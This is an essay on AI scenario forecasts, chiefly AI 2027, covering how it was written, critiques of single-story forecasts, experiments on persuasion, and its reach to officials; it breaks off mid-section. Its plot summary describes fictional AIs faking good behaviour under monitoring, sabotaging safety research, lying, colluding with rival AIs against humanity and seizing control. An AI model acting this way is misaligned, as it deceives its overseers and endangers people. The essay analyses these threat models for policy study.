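# How scenario forecasts of AI influence governance priorities, funding and advocacy

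## What scenario forecasts are and which ones matter here

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of how the future may go, which its writers offer as their best guess and not only as a possibility. Since about 2021, a small group of researchers has used the form to describe how very capable artificial intelligence might arrive, and what companies and governments would do as it did. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example. In it, AI systems take over the work of AI research, advance faster than the people supervising them can follow and, in one of two endings, kill nearly everyone in 2030. Officials, grant-makers and campaigners have read it, so it matters how its writers built it and what they claimed for it.

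### Probabilities, sets of scenarios and single stories

The plainest way to state a belief about the future is a probability: a 30% chance, say, that a certain kind of AI exists by the end of 2030. Anyone can check a long run of such numbers against events and see whether the 30% forecasts came true about three times in ten. A planner learns less from them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that a 20% chance of an event does not tell an official whether any particular course of action would raise or lower it. (Their review comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation, and they disclose that language models did most of the drafting under human direction.)

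An older answer to this difficulty also came from RAND. Herman Kahn, a physicist turned strategist who worked there from the late 1940s until 1961, invented sequences of events to make officers and officials think through how a nuclear war might start, spread and stop. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he described post-war conditions ranging from two million to 160 million dead. He wanted to show readers that the outcomes differed enough to make preparation worthwhile, without claiming that any one of them would happen.

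The oil company Shell brought the practice into business. In the early 1970s Pierre Wack and his colleagues in London gave Shell's managers several accounts of the oil market, including some in which the producing countries held back supply and the price jumped, as it did in the winter of 1973–74. Wack later wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that his team's first scenarios, which only laid out the possibilities, had been of little use to decision-makers. The managers began to listen when the team showed them how many unlikely things had to happen together for business to carry on as usual. Much of the evidence that the exercise helped Shell comes from Wack and others who worked on it, which is a reason for some caution about the field's most famous success.

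Planners call sets of this kind exploratory scenarios. They describe contrasting futures against which to test a plan, without claiming that any one is the most likely. Governments and think tanks have both produced such scenarios for AI. *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, presents scenarios chosen for variety as well as plausibility, so that policy-makers can stress-test policies against them. It still makes some judgements of likelihood, and one of its takeaways is that futures without disruption are unlikely. Sarma and colleagues would like officials to treat AI forecasts in general as futures to test plans against. They note that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is.

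A single best-guess story describes one path with dates, so later readers can see exactly where it went wrong. The forecaster also has to work out how each event leads to the next. But the story itself doesn't show how much probability the forecaster puts on all the other paths.

### Dates, definitions and the most likely year

AI forecasters use several specialized terms. A *timeline* is a probability distribution over when a given AI capability will arrive, and someone with "short" timelines puts much of the probability on the next few years. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do most cognitive work at or above human level. *Superintelligence* is AI that is much better than the best humans at essentially every cognitive task. An *intelligence explosion* is the rapid acceleration in AI progress that would follow if AI systems did AI research, since each better system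 would speed up the research that produces the next.

Forecasters define their terms differently, and these differences can outweigh all others between their forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median year for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116. Rewording a question about the same capability can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. In *AI 2027*, the leading company announces AGI when it has a system that outperforms its own typical employee. *AI 2027* uses "superintelligence" only for a system far beyond the top human experts in every field.

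Even with a fixed definition of AGI, "when do you expect AGI?" has more than one honest answer. Timelines have a long tail of later dates, because AGI cannot arrive before today but unforeseen obstacles could delay it by decades. The invented distribution below, for a forecaster writing in 2025, has that shape.

| Year AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 14% | 20% |
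| 2028 | 11% | 31% |
| 2029 | 8% | 39% |
| 2030 | 6% | 45% |
| 2031 | 5% | 50% |
| 2032–2040 | 25% | 75% |
| After 2040, or never | 25% | 100% |

The *modal year* is 2027, because no other year has a higher probability. The running total reaches 50% in 2031, which is the *median year*. This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving an 80% chance that AGI will come later or not at all. A story needs a specific year, and the mode is a natural choice. But a reader who mistakes that year for the forecaster's median will be four years too early.

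### From a blog post to a website

The AI scenario forecasts that matter here begin with *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), which Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2021. He tried to write a future history that was as realistic as he could make it. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote 2023 as its continuation, and repeated the process for later years. He thought that most stories, unlike real events, are built backwards from an ending the author already has in mind and are meant to prove a point.

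He had started the piece at a workshop run by AI Impacts, a small forecasting think tank. In *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, he recalled that participants interpreted the task very differently. Some wrote ordinary short stories, such as one about a day in 2035 in the life of a woman with an AI husband. He and a few others wrote down events with dates attached.

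In *What 2026 looks like*, the large companies turn their language models into chatbots in 2022. Hype peaks in 2023 and fades in 2024, when the United States and China are fighting over chips with export controls and tariffs. In 2025 an AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts, and developers focus less on making models bigger than on letting them run longer before they answer. AI assistants become useful for serious work in 2026. Much of the text concerns propaganda. By 2026 AI-driven persuasion and censorship have split the internet into a few territories, each with its own permitted opinions, and Western politics is gridlocked. Kokotajlo planned to continue to "singularity/extinction/utopia" but published only as far as 2026, and he expected events to diverge from his account quickly.

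Much of the post held up. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit it with foreseeing chain-of-thought reasoning (models that work through a problem in text before answering), sweeping chip export controls and training runs costing $100 million, all more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo had got it all right, except that the chip restrictions and the Diplomacy result both came in 2022, earlier than the post predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda had not appeared. Neither assessment is independent, since Kokotajlo wrote the post and Alexander is his co-author on AI 2027. The missing propaganda is also a significant error, because it was the post's main prediction about politics. Still, few other people had published anything comparable in 2021, and the post's record became a large part of the case for taking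 the next scenario seriously.

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) is an essay that gives dates for its predictions but doesn't tell a story. Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to keep very capable AI under human control, and by the time the essay drew press attention he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), put the length at 165 pages and 50,000 words, and warned that much of it was speculation and projection. Aschenbrenner extrapolates from past growth in "OOMs", orders of magnitude, meaning tenfold increases in the effective computing behind a model. In his comparison, the increases between GPT-2 and GPT-4 took models from the ability of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student, and he expected another jump of about that size by 2027. He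 called AGI by that year "strikingly plausible", which is a weaker claim than calling it his best guess. He also openly argues for action, in chapters that include "Lock Down the Labs" and "The Free World Must Prevail", as listed in a set of university teaching slides on *Situational Awareness* (2024).

Ten months later the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, which has the same year in its title. By then Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI and left. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, who topped the leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative; Thomas Larsen, who founded the advocacy group Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard; and Alexander. The AI Futures Project is a non-profit that gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor.

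### What happens in AI 2027

The story follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in America and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In 2025, AI agents are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this speedup with a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 3, the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. The multiplier leaves out the gains from buying more computing power, which they estimate account for about half of all AI progress.

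| Date in the story | System | Multiplier | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | OpenBrain pulls ahead of its competitors |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | The company trains it without pause and keeps it in-house |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 200,000 copies run in parallel and take over all coding |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | The White House grasps that an intelligence explosion is under way |
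| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Each copy does AI research better than any human |

In the scenario, AI progress drives political events. In mid-2026 China, with about 12% of the world's AI computing power, begins to merge its companies' research and builds a giant data centre at a nuclear power plant. In February 2027 its spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. In July OpenBrain announces that it has reached AGI and releases a cheaper version of Agent-3. Investors pour money into the company, though the public dislikes it more than ever.

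Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that training has given it goals other than the ones its makers wrote down. It behaves well under observation while working to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to the company. Older models monitoring it find signs that it is sabotaging safety research, and interpretability tools, which give a rough reading of a model's internal states, show it thinking a lot about deception and takeover. The safety team wants to shut it down, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government then puts OpenBrain under a joint committee of officials and executives, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story follows a separate branch for each choice.

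In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which makes itself indispensable to officials and persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons. Chinese AIs make the same case about the United States in Beijing. Both countries set up special zones where AI directs the building of robot factories. In 2029 the two sides' AIs propose a peace, and the governments agree to replace them with a jointly designed successor. The AIs have in fact struck a bargain at humanity's expense. In mid-2030 the successor releases biological weapons that kill nearly everyone, because it needs the land.

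In the slowdown ending, the same vote goes the other way. OpenBrain cuts the channel that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, brings in several dozen outside safety researchers and catches the copies in contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down and trains a weaker model, Safer-1, which has to reason in readable English. To protect America's lead, the president uses emergency powers to give OpenBrain the computing power of rival American companies, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. Researchers have an aligned model by January 2028 and a superintelligent one, Safer-4, by April. A treaty with China follows in July, and both governments replace their chips with ones that can run only treaty-abiding AI. In 2030, after China's own AI has betrayed the Chinese Communist Party, a bloodless coup assisted by drones overthrows the party. Humanity then sets off to settle the solar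 system under a world government that America controls.

The happier ending of AI 2027 includes only a short slowdown. OpenBrain gives up a few months, the arms race resumes, and a committee of perhaps twenty people ends up directing the most powerful technology in history. Kokotajlo and colleagues state in an appendix to the branch point that they are not recommending this ending.

### How the authors wrote it, and what they claimed for it

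The five used the 2021 method but put far more work into it. In the interview with Sun, Kokotajlo estimated that the earlier post took two months of half-time work, while the later one took five people more than half a year of full-time work. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. When the story reached the strangest parts of 2027, they paused to play war games, or tabletop exercises, in which participants take the roles of governments and companies as events unfold. Kokotajlo and colleagues count about 25 of these exercises.

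The authors took ideas from the games more than plot. They considered converting one game directly into the scenario but decided to write the text from scratch. Kokotajlo's favourite example of such an idea is the lie detector. In one session, a player proposed that very capable AI could build a polygraph that worked. Two governments could then test each other's leaders every day on whether they were breaking a treaty, which made treaties credible. A president could also test his own staff for loyalty, and in that game the discovery of who was disloyal led to a coup and a counter-coup. In the published story, the lie detector for humans is a side note to the treaty talks.

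At the end of December 2024, Kokotajlo and his co-authors sent out a draft for the largest of several rounds of comment. More than 100 people replied, including AI researchers, Washington think tank staff and some congressional aides. Alexander then spent a couple of months rewriting the text to make it read well. Kokotajlo insists that this changed the prose but not the events.

AI 2027 has research supplements on computing power, timelines, the speed of AI takeoff, AI goals and security, but none on politics. When Sun asked how the team had modelled politics, Kokotajlo said they had asked people in Washington how things were shaping up, found that nobody knew, and picked a best guess. In an early draft, California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, became law. The bill failed in 2024, and the published version includes no meaningful regulation of AI. The parts closest to a government reader's work,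 such as how a president reacts or whether a treaty holds, therefore have the least research behind them.

The evidence is also weaker for later years. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their account up to the end of 2026 rests largely on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research in their scenario, and the effects compound. They describe their forecast for this period, which contains almost all the dramatic events, as much less grounded.

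*AI 2027* states that its aim is predictive accuracy, not recommendation or exhortation. That describes the race ending better than the slowdown ending. The writers let the race ending come out as it would, then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome, so they knew where it had to finish. They also hoped to start a wide public conversation about how to steer towards good outcomes, so accuracy was not their only aim. Their proposals came later, in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project presents as its recommendation to American policy-makers. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the plan's call for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.

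Kokotajlo conceded to Sun that the probability of exactly this story coming true was extremely small, though he expected events to resemble it broadly. He thought the way to prevent false certainty was to write more stories, until readers had a whole tree of them. The group offered prizes for alternatives and received about fifteen entries, most of which he judged to be of very low quality. So although he wanted scenarios to work rather like Kahn's and Wack's sets, most readers got one story with a fork near the end.

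The date in *AI 2027* needed repeated explanation. When the scenario came out, Alexander subtitled his introduction "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". On 22 November 2025, the authors added a note to the front page to prevent misunderstandings. They wrote that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, and that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year at publication, with medians somewhat later. They have since changed their dates. The scenario starts its intelligence explosion in that modal year but runs it at roughly their median speed. In about a year, AI goes from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything, though the authors think this could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster.

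## Why a detailed story persuades more than a probability

For a story to come true as told, every step in it has to happen. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened. The whole story then has about an 11% chance (0.8^10). If each step is 90% likely, the chance is still only about 35%. Adding another step lowers the chance further, unless that step is certain to follow. Yet readers often find the longer story easier to believe, because the extra step helps explain the others.

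Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps gives the probability of the whole story only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps. A company whose AI already writes all its code is more likely than other companies to have AI that speeds up its research, so adding the second event lowers the story's probability less than it would if the two were unrelated. A critic who multiplies the separate chances of such events will underestimate the story's probability.

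An ending can also be much more likely than any single story that leads to it. Suppose the ten-step story with an 11% chance ends in a treaty, and six different stories, each with a 5% chance, do too. The chance of a treaty is then 41%. So Kokotajlo can call the exact story of AI 2027 extremely improbable and still expect something broadly like it. But a reader who has seen only one story may judge how likely the ending is by how convincing that story is.

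### Experiments on plausible detail

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) studies the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Its best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Almost everyone avoided the error when told only that she was a 31-year-old woman.

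Stories depend more on causes than on character sketches, and causal links can lead people to the same error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second option was chosen by 58%. In another version, the heart attack and the age belonged to two different men, so age no longer helped to explain the heart attack, and the share fell to 29%.

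Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked how likely the police were to reach various conclusions. When one conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the conclusion was that he had killed an employee to stop the employee from talking to the police, 50% did. Adding the motive can only make the conclusion less probable, because it excludes killings for other reasons.

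The study closest to scenario forecasting took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Each participant estimated the probability either of an event in 1983 or of that event together with a possible cause. A few months earlier, 245 students had answered similar questions.

| Who judged | Event | Event alone | Added cause | Event and cause |
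|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

The figures are geometric means, and each person saw only one version of a question. Adding the invasion of Poland to the question more than tripled the forecasters' estimate, although relations could have broken down for many other reasons.

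The forecasters may have reasoned better than this result suggests. None of them contradicted himself, and the mention of Poland reminded the second group of a real danger that the first may have overlooked, so the second group's higher estimate may have been better informed. Tversky and Kahneman explain the smaller effect in the oil question similarly, saying that a large fall in consumption already brings a price rise to mind. Even so, if people judge an event by the causes that come to mind, the estimate of someone reading a single scenario will depend on which causes the writer chose to describe.

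*Burdensome Details*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, advises forecasters to watch for the word "and" and to cut the probability substantially for each added detail. The right cut depends on how likely the detail is given everything before it, so no fixed discount can be right. Changing the question seems to help more. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. In that version, 65% wrongly gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked how many men out of 100, and 11% when they also had to estimate the number of men over 55 first.

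The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many supposed biases disappear when people reason about frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman tested this in experiments published in 2001 and still found conjunction errors in problems worded as frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman had warned that they built their problems to elicit the error, so their results can't show how common it is in ordinary life. Those results do suggest that it could help readers of scenarios to ask in how many futures out of 100 each event happens on its own, and then in how many the events happen together.

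Other experiments tested the effect of imagining an event. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (the study was published in 1978). Those who had imagined a candidate's victory then thought it more likely. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter reported in 1982 that imagining could also change behaviour. They told some householders about the advantages of cable television and asked others to picture themselves enjoying it. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second. But picturing a pleasant evening at home may make people want a product without changing their beliefs about the future.

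*The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which an AI system helped people imagine how a distant policy risk would affect them personally. The system provided the structure and physical detail, and the participants added emotion and a first-person view. The risks felt closer to them than to people who had read an expert-written vignette, by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. The effect on attitudes was weaker and less reliable. In the first experiment, the story included a wait of exactly 14 months, which helped people picture the consequence but also gave them a specific claim to reject.

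### Experiments on messages about AI

A date can make a warning easier to imagine but also easier to dismiss. In an experiment summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three texts predicting that AI would cause job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Earlier dates did not generally make people more worried about losing work, and they did not raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three texts increased worry about unemployment but did not change policy preferences.

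The survey ran in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, so the earliest date, 2026, was about two years away. In each text, experts predicted that machines could replace workers from software engineers to nurses. ScienceBlog reports that the 2060 text caused more worry about the next ten years than the 2026 text did, and that the researchers suspect many people found the nearer date hard to believe. This is a secondary account, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, the experiment is evidence against campaigners' common assumption that a closer date will by itself win support for action.

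Critics also say that stories about human extinction distract people from the harm AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Treatment groups read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

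The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They had no consistent effect on concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The difference did not recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 people. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes.

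So the evidence does not support the complaint that these stories distract the public from other concerns. Survey respondents can worry more about everything at once, but parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited space, so the stories may still displace other subjects there.

Longer texts can shift some opinions within an hour. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about severe dangers from AI and questioned them before and after. Participants became less positive about AI's effect on society. Their answers were more than 147,000 times as probable if opinions had shifted than if they had not (the Bayes factor). They also became less confident that tests could make AI systems safe, but their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed. The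 result on losing control of AI was inconclusive.

The finding on safety tests is weaker than it looks because Hou and colleagues asked different questions on that subject before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so some of the change may come from the questions. They asked the same question about society both times. The experiment mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers, and among the other 718 readers it made little or no difference. What a text claims about AI seems to affect readers more than such choices of wording.

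No published experiment appears to have tested a full scenario such as AI 2027. Existing experiments used headlines a few lines long, or excerpts that warned of dangers without following events from year to year. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, and notes how little research there is on people who hear a structured argument about the subject. However, that audience had chosen to attend. A proper test would randomly assign some people to read the story and others to read the same claims as a list of probabilities, then ask both groups how likely each event was, and ask again some months later. Without such a test, the claim that AI 2027 persuades because of its form is a reasonable inference from experiments on much shorter texts.

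### The charge that the story hides uncertainty and choice

Saffron Huang, who studies the effects of AI on society at the AI company Anthropic, argued from her own reading of AI 2027 that the scenario gives readers an illusion of inevitability. She told Jessica Dai in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* that its writers emphasize their research and forecasting record, then tell a smooth story in which it is hard to connect any particular event to that research. She thinks readers who know little about AI come away believing that the near future is more or less settled.

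The writers say that their margins of error are wide, but Huang thinks the caveat comes too late, because readers have already anchored on the path they were shown. She asks why the writers drew this line and not a completely different one, if honest error bars would fill the whole graph.

Huang also objects to how AI 2027 treats human choice. In the scenario, businesses adopt AI as soon as it is good enough. Huang replies that the economy consists of people making decisions, and that they don't replace their staff the moment research shows a machine can do the work. The scenario then makes humanity's fate depend on whether a committee votes 6–4 or 4–6, which she finds a bleak and oddly neat picture of power. A friend of hers who works in AI safety felt discouraged after reading it. Huang and Dai would have preferred a scenario that marked where a company or government could act differently,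 let readers explore what followed, and came with policy recommendations.

Huang fears that AI 2027 makes disaster look inevitable, but she also thinks it reads too much like science fiction to convince ordinary people. Dai was less sure of the second point and thought newcomers might well find the story compelling. Both reactions are plausible, because in one experiment a specific date helped people imagine a risk but also gave them something to reject. How many readers had either reaction is unknown.

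Others objected to how the story looks and reads. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, called it effective fiction, written like a thriller but "crafted to look like science" with interactive graphs and citations. A more sympathetic review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Thoughts on AI 2027*, called the scenario "unrealistically smooth". Real history includes terrorist attacks, wars and executives who turn out to be criminals. Adding such an event would make the story feel more like history, but it would also make the story less probable, since that particular event is unlikely.

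This problem affects the date as well as the atmosphere, because surprises can delay AI by much more than they can speed it up. A single best-guess story leaves out every unlikely surprise, and therefore most of the possible delays. In the review, humans lose control at the end of 2027 in the most likely story, but the median date is around 2030 or 2031.

### Kokotajlo's reply, and the contest that tested it

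Kokotajlo answers that AI 2027 is only one branch of a tree. At the top of the scenario, he and his colleagues explain that they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague and accepted the drawback of depicting only "one of many possible futures". In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, he acknowledged that some people thought the group was more confident than it was, though he thought most did not.

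He also argues that writing a scenario exposes possibilities the writer had overlooked. Besides the lie detectors that came out of the war games, he cites an unpublished scenario he wrote at OpenAI. While writing it, he realised that once one company pulls ahead, its rivals have a new reason to demand regulation and raise alarms about safety. For *What 2026 looks like*, he had to consider what chatbots would say when people asked about their feelings, and whether companies would train them to give dull answers.

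These are good examples, and Tversky and Kahneman accepted this use of scenarios. They thought stories could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, and objected only to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. But it is the writer who makes these discoveries. A reader of the finished story learns about the lie detector without having searched through the alternatives, and may only find the future more vivid.

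A detailed story does give readers a more definite claim to dispute than a bare probability of catastrophe would. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, expected AI to take longer than the scenario allows but set the dates aside. He disputed the assumption that the leading AI quickly gains enormous destructive power while everyone else's defences stay about where they are. He could find that assumption because the story described how the AI's attack succeeds.

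As published, though, AI 2027 has only two branches. They split in October 2027, after AI has surpassed human researchers, so both endings share the same early arrival date. Readers who compare them will think about what a committee should do with such a system, but won't see a future in which it arrives ten years later. At the time of the interview, Kokotajlo's group was working on two more branches and hoped other people would write the rest.

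The contest tested that hope. It offered thousands of dollars in prizes, yet Kokotajlo found most of the 15 or so entries weak. In one, life went on as normal until a superintelligence hacked its way out of a data centre and took over. In another, the Pope gave a speech and the world moved peacefully to global governance. He marked both down for implausibility. Others skipped large parts of the timeline or left important questions unanswered.

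The only account of the entries comes from Kokotajlo, who was judging rivals to his own forecast. Plausibility was his main criterion, and a scenario that differs greatly from AI 2027 will tend to look implausible to someone who believes AI 2027 is the best guess. The examples he gave do sound thin, though, so his verdict may not be due to bias. The effort required probably explains more of the result, since few outsiders could put as much work into a scenario as the AI 2027 team had, for only a chance at a prize. Kokotajlo suggested that critics instead accept most of AI 2027 and rewrite it from the first point where they disagree. An alternative written this way takes less work, but it keeps every assumption AI 2027 makes before that point.

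Better alternatives existed outside the contest. Kokotajlo praised *The History of the Future* by Rudolf Laine, which covers politics and ordinary life as well as technology, period by period. The five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations range from a new AI winter (a long slump in progress) to an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo most wanted to hear from people at AI companies who expect things to go well. He asked them for at least a tenth of the detail in AI 2027, including how they would make AI safe and who would control it.

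He had already seen something close to the full tree. At workshops his group ran, each participant had three hours to write a scenario, and the organisers taped the results to a wall, with the fastest futures at one end and the slowest at the other. People walked along it and argued about where their stories diverged. The sessions were confidential, so he could not put the scenarios online.

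## How scenarios reach officials, and what changes when they do

A scenario can convince an official without changing anything the official does. Claims about the influence of AI 2027 often overlook this. They assume that if a powerful person read the story and a policy resembling it followed, the story caused the policy. Such claims are easier to check when sorted into three levels of influence, because each level needs its own evidence.

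| Level of influence | What has happened | Evidence that would show it | What people mistake for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | An official has read or cited the scenario | The official's own statement, or a citation in a document | Website traffic, or praise from other readers |
| Concepts | The official reasons with the scenario's ideas | Ideas specific to the scenario that the official did not use before | Ideas already common in government |
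| Decision | The official decided differently because of it | Drafts, minutes or a participant's account, or a comparison with officials who had not read it | A later policy that resembles the story |

Officials don't have to pass through these levels in order. An official can pick up a scenario's ideas from an aide without reading it, or know the text well and reject it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, reacted angrily when AI 2027's forecast date moved, according to Marcus in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. So AI 2027 had the attention of at least one senior adviser who wanted the opposite policy.

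### From the website to the briefing room

The AI Futures Project (2025) reported in a funding appeal on Manifund, a donation website, that the site for its AI 2027 scenario had drawn about one million unique visitors. It also listed a *New York Times* article, appearances on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast and on one from Lawfare, a publication about national security law, and well-attended talks at organisations it described as influential.

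A million visitors is a large audience for a long text about AI research, but some people may have been counted twice, because visitor-counting software generally recognises browsers and a person may use both a phone and a laptop. The count also includes people who left after a paragraph. The group's blog had 5,000 subscribers, one for every 200 visitors. Neither figure measures how many readers worked in government. Both come from an organisation asking for money, so they are probably the most favourable figures available, though that is no reason to think them false.

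Press coverage may matter mainly because it leads officials to read the scenario itself. US Vice President JD Vance said he had read the scenario but hadn't listened to the podcast about it. In *AI #117*, the blogger thezvi took Vance's remark, and the news that Ivanka Trump had read Situational Awareness, as encouragement to write long essays. He quoted the writer Patrick McKenzie, who pointed out that senior politicians and their staff will read something anyway, and that without such essays it may be an explainer on a news site. Ivanka Trump had no government post when the essay appeared, so her reading it shows that it reached someone close to power but doesn't meet even the first level for an official.

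Briefings are harder to trace because they usually leave no public record. The group said in its appeal that it would keep accepting meeting requests from members of Congress and other policy-makers. Outsiders may overestimate the effect of these meetings if they believe the people who held them, or underestimate it because an official who changed course after a private conversation has no reason to say so publicly.

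Getting an official to read a scenario takes different skills from getting a clause into a bill. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who made a small donation, admired AI 2027 and thought its authors could plausibly win a good deal of political attention. But he commented on the appeal that he would be much more optimistic if they hired someone with substantial policy or lobbying experience.

### Tabletop exercises

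In a tabletop exercise, officials have to make the decisions themselves. The AI Futures Project's version takes about four hours and has eight to fourteen players. Each takes a role, such as the American president, China or the head of the leading AI company, and tries to act as that actor really would. The group put its total at about 35 games in 2025. That makes 280 to 490 places, filled by fewer people if anyone played twice.

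According to the AI Futures Project, demand spread entirely by word of mouth, and two players said the exercise had caused them to change their career path. Those are real decisions, but they concern the players' own work. The group also planned several sessions for senior officials in Washington in May 2025 and hoped, if they went well, to reach hundreds of people there within the year. These plans come from an appeal for funds, which is evidence that the group intended to hold the sessions, but not that senior officials came or did anything differently afterwards.

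There is good reason to expect an exercise to affect people more than a text does. Players can discover possibilities they had overlooked, much as a scenario's writer does. Someone playing the president may find that an AI company's chief executive knows far more about its new system than the White House does, or that a treaty offer looks like a trick to the other side.

Players can't easily tell what they discovered in the game from what its designers assumed. The exercise draws on AI 2027. A player who comes away convinced that a president would have only a few weeks to decide may have learned something about how governments behave under pressure, or she may have absorbed the designers' forecast of how fast AI will advance. Only the lesson about governments would still hold if AI developed over fifteen years.

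In Intelligence Rising, an older game, players also represent governments and companies competing to develop AI. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues published lessons from 43 games over four years, based on what facilitators remembered. Races between players tended to make the game world less stable. Players often reached international agreements, which then proved hard to keep, and cybersecurity mattered a great deal. These patterns in how people play are useful for deciding what to worry about, but the study wasn't designed to show whether playing changed what officials later wrote.

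A better test would not be difficult to run. More people want places than the organisers can supply, so they could draw lots for an early session, ask everyone the same policy questions beforehand and six months later, and compare those who had played with those still waiting. For now, the cost of the sessions limits how many people can play and how much data the organisers can collect. Austin Chen, who approved the project's appeal on Manifund, said the exercise seemed to need an expert facilitator in the room and suggested an online version or a board game. The group replied that it was considering both.

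### What Vance said in Rome

In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), he asked how fast the AI revolution was really happening and whether machines would destroy their makers. His next guest was Vance, whom he interviewed at the American embassy in Rome. In that interview, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, they talked mostly about immigration, trade and religion. Douthat introduced the subject of AI by calling Vance the administration's point person on it, then asked how likely an AI-driven economic revolution was during the president's term and how much Vance worried about the harm AI might do.

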